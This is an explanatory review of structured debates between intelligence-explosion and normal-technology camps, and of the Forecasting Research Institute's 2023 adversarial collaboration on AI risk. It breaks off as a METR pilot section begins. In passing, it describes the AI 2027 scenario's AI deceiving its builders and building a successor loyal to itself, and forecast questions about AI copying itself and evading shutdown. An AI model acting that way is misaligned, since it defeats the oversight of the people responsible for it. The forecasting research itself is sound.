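# Structured exchanges between intelligence explosion proponents and normal-technology skeptics, 2023 to 2026

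## The two positions and the kinds of exchange between them

Researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence disagree about what will happen once AI systems can do the work of improving AI. Explosion proponents think an intelligence explosion is likely, meaning a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability once AI systems do most or all of that work. They usually expect it within about a decade. Others hold the normal-technology view that AI's effects will arrive gradually, through deployment and adaptation, as those of electricity and the internet did. Since 2023, people on the two sides have argued directly with each other in forecasting studies, recorded debates, a closed workshop, a jointly written essay and shared attempts at measurement.

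The best-known statements of the two positions appeared within two weeks of each other. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April, tells a month-by-month story of an intelligence explosion at a fictional American company. By December 2027 in the story, a system called Agent-5 far surpasses the best human AI researchers, advises cabinet officials and members of Congress, and deceives the people who built it. The Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, on 15 April. The AI 2027 team often asks Narayanan and Kapoor what they think the world will look like in 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it will look pretty much like 2025.

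### The explosion argument

AI companies already use AI systems to write code and help run experiments. The explosion argument extends this practice into a loop called recursive self-improvement. AI takes over part of the work of AI research, so the research goes faster and produces better AI, which can take over more of the work. For each turn of the loop, Kokotajlo and colleagues give a number for how many times faster their fictional company, OpenBrain, improves its algorithms than it would with no AI help.

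| Date in the scenario | Who does the research | Pace of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Human researchers, with Agent-1 as an assistant | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Human researchers, each managing a team of Agent-2 copies | 3 times |
| March 2027 | 200,000 copies of Agent-3 write the code; humans still guide the research | 4 times |
| August 2027 | Mostly AI systems | 25 times |
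| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human | 50 times |

The step from 3 to 4 is surprisingly small. By March 2027 OpenBrain has coding labour equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at thirty times normal speed, but it gains very little from them. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding. Someone must still decide which experiments are worth running, a skill they call research taste, and AI systems acquire it slowly because feedback takes so long to arrive. Once Agent-4 has that skill too, the scarce resource is computing power for experiments.

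The wider economy in the story lags well behind this progress. In October 2027, when OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. Unemployment has risen by only about one percentage point, so someone watching the employment statistics would have had almost no warning. The danger also begins inside the company. OpenBrain never releases Agent-4 to the public, but relies on it for research and for its own cybersecurity. In the darker of the two endings, Agent-4 uses that position to design a successor that serves Agent-4.

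The scenario's calendar was never the team's central forecast. The year 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year, not his median, and in *Introducing AI 2027* one team member suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. In mid-2026, Kokotajlo and two fellow forecasters estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving at about 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed.

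### The normal-technology chain

Narayanan and Kapoor present their view as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability, incoherent. They expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI systems, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling them. They describe this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

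Their reasoning follows the stages between a new capability and its effect on society. The first is invention, when researchers find a new method or train a better model. Companies then build products on it, and people and firms decide to adopt them. The last stage is adaptation, when organisations change how they work and legislatures change the law. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates the early stages with an example from legal practice: the next version of a language model is an invention, a better legal research tool that runs on it is a product, and persuading law firms to use the tool throughout the firm is a separate task.

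Each link has what Narayanan and Kapoor call a speed limit, a bound on progress that the outside world sets. Narayanan describes these limits in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference. Researchers cluster around the same ideas. Products are held up by the gap between what a model can do once and what it does reliably. Users need time to learn new tools, and safety concerns hold them back. Organisations restructure slowly, as factories did when they switched to electricity. Each link also needs its own measure, which matters a good deal for attempts to settle the dispute. Benchmarks measure methods, controlled studies of users measure products, surveys measure adoption, and only economic indicators measure adaptation. Passing the bar exam is therefore evidence about methods and not about the later links, since lawyers, as Narayanan remarks, do not spend their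 days answering bar exam questions.

His favourite evidence is that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. This is good evidence that having access to a tool is different from relying on it, but weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because the economy also lags in the AI 2027 scenario.

A stronger argument is that slow adoption also slows invention. If AI systems can no longer learn much more from text on the internet, they must learn by doing, and each generation has to wait until people have put the last one to use. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary that compares the two documents, contrasts two cases from the essay. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed every human at chess after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve by practice, but they practise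 on real roads, and this has taken about two decades. Much of the dispute is about which case AI research resembles. Code runs in seconds and a computer can check the result, which favours the chess comparison, but large training runs take months, and nobody can quickly tell whether a research direction was worth pursuing.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main conclusion from the chain is that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, so society has many points at which to intervene and can worry less about the speed of development. They extend this to recursive self-improvement, arguing that an AI system that redesigns itself still cannot remove external limits, such as regulation or the need for experiments involving people. Kokotajlo and colleagues would hardly accept that harm begins with deployment, since Agent-4 does its damage before any release. One could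 answer that putting a system in charge of the company's cybersecurity is already a reckless deployment. The disagreement would then be about whether companies will be careful with systems they use only internally, which is a narrower question than the speed of technology.

### Two calculations

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that bears the name of Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from speeding up only part of a job. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest goes at its old speed, then

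overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does 90 per cent of research work a hundred times faster, research as a whole goes 1/(0.1 + 0.9/100), or about 9, times faster. If AI speeds up only half of the work by the same factor, research goes about 2 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make research at most 10 times faster in the first case and 2 times faster in the second, because the rest of the work would take as long as before.

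The formula can also be used to work out how much of the research has not sped up. If practically unlimited coding labour makes research only four times as fast, as in March 2027 of the scenario, then about a quarter of the work still runs at its old speed. For research to go fifty times as fast, that share can be at most 2 per cent. Kokotajlo and colleagues did not derive their numbers this way, and the law leaves out the possibility that researchers with better judgement learn more from each experiment and so need fewer of them. Still, the calculation shows how much has to change between March and September. Skeptics tend to think the share that has not sped up is large and will shrink slowly. Proponents reply that better AI will keep reducing it.

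Amdahl's law says nothing about whether one gain leads to the next. For that, Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a returns parameter, *r*: the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. They ask about a software-only explosion, one that better algorithms drive on a fixed stock of computing hardware. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency needs more effort than the last, by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). But AI now supplies the effort, and after each doubling the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers. Dividing by two gives the time that each doubling takes relative to the one before:

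2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

Growth is exponential when *r* = 1, accelerates when *r* is higher, and slows when it is lower. Each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last if *r* = 2, and twice as long if *r* = 0.5. If the first doubling took a month and *r* stayed at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about three and a half months. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to lower *r* before then, but do not know how much progress would come first.

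Progress would continue even if *r* were below 1. In their example with *r* = 0.7, the first doubling takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a roughly thirtyfold improvement in just under a year. They estimate, very roughly, that this is close to the overall pace of progress when they wrote, which included gains from new hardware. So two people who disagree about whether *r* exceeds 1 can both expect large improvements in the first year.

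Eth and Davidson think *r* probably exceeds 1, because software efficiency has been growing faster than the research effort that goes into it. In image recognition, OpenAI found that the best systems of 2017 needed one eighteenth of the computing power that equivalent performance had required in 2012. But researchers made these gains while their supply of computing power was growing, and in a software-only explosion it would stay fixed. If new algorithms depend on ever larger experiments, the historical figure overstates what AI researchers could do with the machines they have. Eth and Davidson take this objection seriously, along with the objection that each new system takes months to train. They reply that better algorithms have also reduced the resources that experiments and training need, so there may be ways around both problems. This reply seems to me the weakest part of their argument,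 and it draws most of the criticism in later exchanges.

Neither calculation covers the whole normal-technology chain. *r* measures how fast software improves, but a hospital or a law firm may take just as long to reorganise whether *r* is high or low. A person could accept an *r* of 3 and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the economy.

### Formats of exchange

Written rebuttals have not served the two sides well. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, answered the normal-technology essay at length, and Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that he mostly talked past them. They declined to reply point by point because they expected to talk past him too. Their complaint was about cruxes, questions on which two people differ and whose answers would change their views of the larger dispute. Recursive self-improvement is a crux for Alexander. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is not one for them,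 because they expect outside bottlenecks to hold whether or not it happens. In a footnote, however, they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives, so it is at least partly a crux for them too.

They prefer moderated conversations, and by September 2025 had taken part in eight to ten in about a year. The two parties talk in private and edit the transcript before publication, so each can ask naive questions without embarrassment. Public debate instead encourages speakers to defend a position. They rarely state a probability that somebody could later check, though a good opponent can force them to say which assumption their argument depends on most.

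Forecasting studies collect probabilities. In the most demanding kind, organisers recruit people from opposing camps, ask them all the same questions about what will happen by set dates, have them exchange reasons and then ask again. This is a form of adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design or take part in a study together to find what evidence would settle the matter. Comparing the answers from before and after the exchange shows whose forecasts changed and by how much. The method's weakness is that the questions people care about most may take decades to resolve.

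A closed workshop produces vocabulary rather than numbers. One in July 2025 produced four descriptions of what automated research might look like. A joint statement demands more of its signatories because both sides must accept every sentence, which also tempts them to choose words that each side can interpret differently. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini organised the joint statement between the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams.

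With a shared test, the parties agree in advance on something to measure. The need is greater than it sounds, since the two sides disagree even about the present: they look at the same adoption figures and reach opposite conclusions about how fast AI is spreading. One modest example is a survey in which people forecast AI progress over 2025. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, analysed the results together with the AI Digest and the research group Epoch AI, in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

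### What counts as narrowing

Cordial exchanges are common in this dispute, but four other outcomes are better signs that a disagreement has narrowed. The clearest is a changed probability, though the change may have a cause other than the exchange. Kokotajlo, for example, moved his median date later during 2025, to around 2030, without being persuaded by an opponent. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records his explanation that events were running somewhat slower than the scenario.

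An agreed crux is useful even if nobody's forecast moves, because both sides then know where to look. An agreed test is more useful, provided the parties say beforehand which result would count against which side. The fourth outcome is a disagreement that moves to a later date. Two people who once differed about 2027 may find that they now expect the same 2027 and differ only about 2035. This is some progress, since it rules out some tests that wouldn't distinguish their views, but it can also be a way to postpone finding out who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor make such shifts hard to observe because they decline to describe 2035 or 2045 when explosion proponents press them to. They say scenario forecasting makes sense only within the other worldview.

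Narayanan and Kapoor value agreement on policy above agreement in belief. The two are separate because people can support the same law for incompatible reasons.

### Where the camps do not line up

The division into two camps is convenient but somewhat misleading. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the name of skeptics, and place their expectations about labour towards the aggressive end of the range among economists. They warn that mixing the two worldviews risks an inconsistent hodgepodge. But they also grant that their economic and safety arguments are largely independent, and that a person may coherently accept one without the other, as some readers do. In May 2026, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they discussed the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them that AI will change the labour market slowly but disagrees about its dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that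 an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adapt.

Views on economic growth also don't match the division between the two camps. Some researchers doubt a software-only intelligence explosion but still expect explosive economic growth once AI and robots can replace human labour throughout the economy and the number of both keeps rising. They doubt the mechanism in *AI 2027*, but their growth forecast is radical by the standards of *AI as Normal Technology*.

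Some studies sorted people by how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction, not by how fast they expected AI to improve. The two beliefs often go together, but a person may fear a catastrophe eighty years away, or expect an intelligence explosion within five years and think it will go well.

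## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran an adversarial collaboration on whether AI would destroy humanity by 2100. It recruited 11 people who were seriously worried about this and 11 who thought it very unlikely, and gave them eight weeks to work out why they disagreed. FRI grouped participants by the harm they expected, so the two groups do not correspond exactly to intelligence explosion proponents and normal-technology skeptics. Still, several skeptics argued that new technology takes a long time to spread, and several concerned participants expected AI to speed up its own development.

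### The gap that FRI wanted to explain

The collaboration followed FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with FRI, its 169 forecasters were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, generalists whose predictions had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. They forecast and discussed threats such as nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI in four stages. FRI gave them incentives to predict accurately and to share their most persuasive arguments.

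*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), FRI's report on the later collaboration, gives the tournament's figures for AI. The median AI expert saw a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster a 0.38 per cent chance. For a broader category of AI catastrophe, the medians were 12 and 2.13 per cent. Experts worried more than superforecasters about every extinction risk in the tournament, but the difference was much larger for AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed paper on the tournament, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

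The two groups often agreed about the near future. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. Both dates were too late. But this five-year difference can hardly explain the eightfold difference in their estimates of extinction risk.

Some readers blamed the tournament itself for the lack of agreement. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants, perhaps including some of the experts, had never really encountered the arguments for extinction. Peter McCluskey, who took part, had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant complained that people posted less as the months went on. FRI designed the collaboration partly to test whether better-informed people who spent more time on AI alone would come closer together, as these criticisms implied.

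### Participants and method

All 11 skeptics came from the tournament, where they had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent and written good explanations of their forecasts. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. For the concerned camp, FRI looked for people likely to put the risk of catastrophe above 10 per cent. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject.

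FRI chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between them does not indicate how far experts in general disagree. The skeptics had also heard the arguments in an earlier tournament and kept their risk estimates below 1 per cent, so it is less surprising that a second round did not persuade them. Because nearly all the skeptics were superforecasters and all the concerned participants were domain experts, the study cannot separate what people believed about AI from how their work had taught them to think.

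Participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below one trillion dollars a year. Under this definition, an AI takeover that left most people alive and reasonably prosperous would not count.

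FRI asked the skeptics to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky arguing that AI could cause very rapid change, along with other material on AI risk. It also arranged three question-and-answer sessions, which most of the skeptics attended, with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Most discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on points of disagreement and stepped in a few times when people became combative. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other camp. The pair summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls.

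The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant, partly because skeptics had extra reading and sessions with no equivalent for the concerned camp. The study was therefore a better test of whether the case for AI risk persuades skeptics than of whether the skeptical case persuades anyone.

Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into precise questions, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. It asked for forecasts on 33 questions, at about ten minutes per question, and then on four, at about an hour each.

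### How to score a crux

For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it was. Those two numbers and a person's overall forecast determine the chance of catastrophe if the answer is no. Writing *U* for the catastrophe and *C* for a yes, the law of total probability requires that

P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U* | *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*U* | not *C*)

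A person's forecast today must equal the average of the forecasts they would make after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. FRI discarded six of 647 sets of forecasts because they broke this rule, and another seven because they implied that a "no" answer would make catastrophe either certain or impossible.

An invented example shows how the scoring works. Ana puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and Ben puts it at 3 per cent. Both think a widely used safety technique has a 25 per cent chance of failing by 2030. Ana would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 50 per cent if it failed and lower it to 10 per cent if it held. Ben thinks the technique is irrelevant and would stay at 3 per cent either way. Ana also thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that an AI system will escape from its developer and copy itself onto other computers, while Ben puts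 this at 5 per cent. If it happened, both would put the chance of catastrophe at 41 per cent. If it did not, Ana would lower her estimate to 6 per cent and Ben would lower his to 1 per cent.

| | Ana | Ben | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20% | 3% | 17 |
| The technique fails | 50% | 3% | 47 |
| The technique holds | 10% | 3% | 7 |
| An AI system escapes | 41% | 41% | 0 |
| No AI system escapes | 6% | 1% | 5 |

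The numbers are consistent with the law. For Ana, 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 10 = 20 and 0.4 × 41 + 0.6 × 6 = 20. For Ben, 0.05 × 41 + 0.95 × 1 = 3.

Ana would learn about as much from either question. FRI measures this as the value of information, which compares a person's forecast *p* with the forecast *q* that they would make after hearing the answer:

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

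The value of information is the average of D over the two answers, weighted by their probabilities. FRI usually reports it as a percentage of the maximum, which is what a person would gain by learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens. The safety technique scores 17 per cent for Ana and zero for Ben, and the escape scores 19 per cent for Ana.

Only the escape question would bring Ana and Ben closer together, shrinking their gap from 17 points to 0 or 5. The safety technique question would leave them 47 or 7 points apart, depending on the answer, and the weighted average of those gaps is again 17. FRI has a separate measure for this, the value of discrimination, which compares how much two people disagree now with how much they would disagree, on average, after the answer. It is positive if they would move closer and negative if they would move apart.

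Since Ana and Ben disagree about how likely an escape is, FRI needs a compromise probability to calculate that average. It takes the geometric mean of their odds, which here gives about 16 per cent. If FRI used Ana's own probability of an escape instead, the average of her possible future forecasts would be 20 per cent, the same as her current forecast. Her average falls to about 12 per cent only because the compromise makes an escape less likely than she thinks it is. A question can therefore be rated as good for bringing people together largely because they disagree about what the answer will be.

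### Who moved, and why

| Forecast of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Almost all of the convergence came from the concerned camp, where six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and near the end of the project many leading figures in AI signed a public statement about the risk. One of the three cut their forecast from 60 to 30 per cent, partly for this reason. A fourth participant had found that the arrival of *Homo sapiens* was less disastrous for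 other human species than they had assumed, and a fifth gave no reason. The sixth said the project's discussions had led them to shift some probability to takeovers in which people survive, an outcome the question leaves out.

Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs, and a tenth corrected a typing error. Several of the reasons had little to do with AI. One skeptic doubled a forecast after noticing that most other people's were higher. Another estimated a 50 per cent chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, and concluded that it must already be too low. This was a good application of the rule that a person's current forecast should equal the average of the forecasts they might hold later, weighted by probability. The skeptic with the highest forecast raised it in response to an argument about the goals that advanced AI might develop,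 but later lowered it by a larger amount because regulation seemed likely to slow the technology.

So events did more than argument to bring the camps together, through political attention that participants had not predicted. When FRI asked about policies that might be in force by 2030, concerned participants often said these would not change their forecasts much. A few of them then changed their forecasts substantially because of a few weeks of political attention. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge the inconsistency. It casts some doubt on all the study's conditional forecasts, since the scores depend on people knowing how they would react to news.

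Small shifts are common when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) draws on a survey of 29 scholars who had completed 13 such projects in various fields. About 34 per cent of the answers described a change of belief, 24 per cent described none, and 41 per cent were classed as complicated. Some of those scholars had new experimental results to respond to, whereas FRI's participants had mostly reading, discussion and each other's forecasts.

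### Did they understand each other?

To test whether the camps disagreed because they misunderstood each other, FRI asked everyone at the end for the best three arguments on each side. Concerned participants described the skeptics' case much as the skeptics did: extinction would need many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the arguments for the risk are theoretical. The skeptics knew that the concerned camp thought alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was hard and unsolved. They also knew the arguments about rapid progress and commercial pressure.

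However, the skeptics' version of the concerned case left out the first argument on the concerned camp's own list, that *survival* would need many things to go right. A reader pointed out the omission in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, an online summary from March 2024. Some participants also said that the other camp misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" at the start of the report and "strong" at the end, and "moderate" seems right. Lack of effort is easier to rule out, at least for the skeptics, who put in a median of 80 hours.

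### The strongest cruxes

FRI found little sign that learning what happened by 2030 would bring the camps much closer together, as it should if they differed mainly about what would happen in the next few years. The table gives median forecasts for some of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not satisfy the law of total probability.

| By 2030 | Chance of yes: concerned, skeptics | Concerned forecast of catastrophe: if yes, if no | Skeptics' forecast of catastrophe: if yes, if no |
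|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.1% |
| The computing power needed for the best performance in a major area of AI falls a hundredfold within a month | 15%, 2% | 32%, 23.1% | 0.3%, 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
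| The median superforecaster from the tournament puts the risk at 5 per cent or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 16.7% | 1%, 0.02% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous problems in mathematics | 10%, 20% | 20%, 23.8% | 0.12%, 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4 per cent a year from 2023 | 25%, 10% | 25%, 25% | 0.1%, 0.1% |

The best question for bringing skeptics and concerned participants closer together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild. Counting its quick and in-depth versions together, this question ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. No other question ranked first for more than seven.

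Rosenberg and colleagues use the median pair, whom they call Yael and Blake, to work through the best crux that 22 people found in two months. Yael, who is concerned, puts the risk of catastrophe at 22.9 per cent and would move to 30.5 per cent after a yes and 19.4 per cent after a no. Blake, a skeptic, puts it at 0.2 per cent and would barely move either way. Yael thinks a yes is 31.5 per cent likely and Blake 15 per cent, so the calculation uses a compromise probability of about 22 per cent. Their gap of 22.7 points would widen to about 30 after a yes and narrow to about 19 after a no. The weighted average is 21.7 points, only one point less than the current gap. On FRI's logarithmic measure, the crux would reduce the disagreement by 5.35 per cent, which Rosenberg and colleagues translate into 1.2 points.

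The two camps would converge mainly if evaluators found no dangerous abilities for years, which would reassure the concerned group. If the evaluators did find such abilities, the median skeptic's estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, but only to 1 per cent.

Resolving the question about alignment researchers would widen the disagreement between the camps. Concerned participants would be much less worried if those researchers became less worried and somewhat more worried if they did not, which is the more likely outcome. Most skeptics would disregard the researchers' views altogether. For each camp, the most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is less likely to reflect tribal loyalty than a belief that when people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen new evidence.

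Six questions had no value for the median member of either camp, including those on faster American growth, compulsory testing of AI systems before release, and AI systems that write academic review articles and popular apps on their own. More than half of the participants saw little connection between 4 per cent growth and the risk of catastrophe, and some pointed out that America had grown that fast in the late 1990s. The economic statistics often cited in the wider dispute would therefore have resolved very little of the disagreement here.

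The mathematics question asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, a problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list still unsolved at the time of the study, or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The skeptics thought this twice as likely as the concerned camp did. Both camps' forecasts implied that a yes would barely change their level of concern, and would make the concerned camp slightly less worried. The camps were right to treat the question as a poor crux for settling the question of catastrophe, but their answers show that people who predict more harm from AI don't necessarily predict faster progress in every area.

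### How reliable are the scores?

With 11 people in each camp, a different group could easily have produced a different ranking of the questions. To check this, FRI drew thousands of random samples from the real participants, with repeats allowed, and ranked the questions again for each sample.

The highest-ranked questions mostly stayed at the top, but the order of many others was largely noise. The Forecasting Research Institute's public package, *adversarial-collab*, contains the analysis code and the participants' forecasts under aliases, so others can repeat the calculations.

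Thinking for longer also changed some answers. FRI asked twice about the risk of existential catastrophe if two AI-caused disasters happened, the second larger than the first. The median concerned participant put the risk at 37 per cent in the ten-minute forecasts and 17 per cent in the hour-long ones. The hour-long figure was lower than the figure if the disasters did not happen. Individual answers ran from 6 to 90 per cent.

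Vague definitions are also a problem, even for the best crux. One reader asked what it means for an AI system to evade shutdown. It could mean that when someone switches off one copy, the others start a replacement, or that the system can break into secure private computing clusters and run there, which would take a team of human engineers. Some skeptics who thought a yes fairly likely expected the evaluators to accept a weak version. A concerned participant whom FRI calls Ume would have lowered their forecast from 60 to 3 per cent after a yes, reasoning that a hostile system clever enough to pass the test would be unlikely to reveal itself, so one that did pass was probably not hostile. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that people may picture different events when they forecast the same question, and say that tighter wording would reduce the problem but not remove it.

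### Longer horizons and lesser harms

The two camps' forecasts were much closer when FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause at least one of three outcomes by 3023: human extinction, a fall in population to below half its 2023 level, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The median estimate was 40 per cent among concerned participants and 30 per cent among skeptics. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) made this similarity the main point of its summary for a general audience.

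| At least one of the bad outcomes occurs | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The two camps agree on the total risk but disagree widely about its timing. The concerned camp expects the danger to be mostly over by 2100, while the skeptics expect most of it to come later. They also have different outcomes in mind. The concerned camp's median probability that an AI intentionally causes human extinction by 2100 was 12 per cent, compared with 0.02 per cent for the skeptics. But the skeptics gave a slightly higher chance than the concerned camp that people would use AI to make life miserable, for example through a surveillance state. Forecasters have no record of accuracy over a thousand years, and most evidence about their skill comes from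 questions that resolve within two years.

The wider definition shows that many skeptics took AI risk seriously. One said that a 1 per cent risk was high, and another said that a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance.

### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that different long-run expectations explain much of the disagreement, and that these reflect more general differences about how the world works. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and thought extinction would require a long chain of unlikely steps. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and thought it was survival that depended on a chain of steps. For example, if extinction requires five steps with a 30 per cent chance each, the risk is about 0.2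 per cent, but if survival requires five safeguards that each work 80 per cent of the time, the chance of survival is only about a third.

The concerned camp also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) online summary disagreed about what to make of this. One suspected special pleading unless the same people trusted such arguments on other subjects. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record supports the opposing view. A third answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a bad sign for an argument. The last point is weakened by how FRI chose its skeptics, who came from the people still unpersuaded after the tournament.

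The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence against a near-term one. It consists largely of comments participants made during the collaboration, and FRI did not test whether the two camps reason differently about subjects other than AI.

### Speed or harm?

Both camps expected AI to surpass humans at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work by 2100. The median skeptic thought this 90 per cent likely, and the median concerned participant 88 per cent. But the camps disagreed when FRI asked what year AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median answer was 2450 among skeptics and 2045 among concerned participants, and three skeptics answered never.

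The skeptics' reasons for the long delay resemble the normal-technology view. They expected that some tasks would be hard to automate and would still need humans, as with self-driving cars. They also expected slow progress in robotics, a shortage of useful training data and decisions not to deploy powerful systems. Concerned participants replied that human-level AI would be cheap to run and would speed up AI research itself. They gave a 43 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in at least one year by 2070, against 2 per cent for the skeptics. Every skeptic gave a lower probability of such growth than every concerned participant.

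Speed therefore accounts for part of the dispute, but the conditional forecasts suggest that it is the smaller part. A hundredfold gain in efficiency within a month was about as close as the study came to asking about an intelligence explosion, and participants tended to read it as a sign that AI could improve itself. Given such a gain, the median forecast of catastrophe was 32 per cent among concerned participants and 0.3 per cent among skeptics. The median skeptic put the risk at 0.5 per cent with explosive growth and 0.1 per cent without it. A skeptic with those forecasts who adopted the concerned camp's 43 per cent chance of explosive growth would put the overall risk at 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × 0.1, or about 0.3 per cent, far below the concerned camp's 20 per cent.

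Both camps were divided over how explosive growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Of the 22 participants, ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took such growth as evidence of dangerous power, and others as evidence that people had learned to control powerful systems.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about what advanced AI would want. Skeptics argued that only a small share of possible goals would require getting rid of humans, and one pointed out that people do not try to hunt down every cockroach. Concerned participants thought that almost any ambitious goal would give an AI system reasons to gather resources and remove threats, and that humans could die as a side effect. The same skeptic objected that nobody could check this claim by observation or mathematics. The METR question appealed to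 both camps partly because it would test some of the theory in practice.

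## Forecasting panels on AI-driven AI research, 2025 and 2026

The 2023 collaboration was mainly about catastrophe, and its forecasters considered an intelligence explosion only in passing. By 2025 FRI was asking directly whether AI systems that do AI research would make AI improve much faster, and what would happen to the world if they did. It asked 18 people in a pilot with METR, and then a much larger panel that takes a new survey every month. By then, enough of the 2022 tournament's questions had resolved for FRI to check which group's AI forecasts had been more accurate.

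### How the pilot defined acceleration

METR published the results of the pilot in August 2025. The participants were ten superforecasters and eight people with experience forecasting AI, whom METR calls experts. One of the eight had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a relevant subject, and three more had done machine learning research. METR warns that the eight do not represent AI experts in general.

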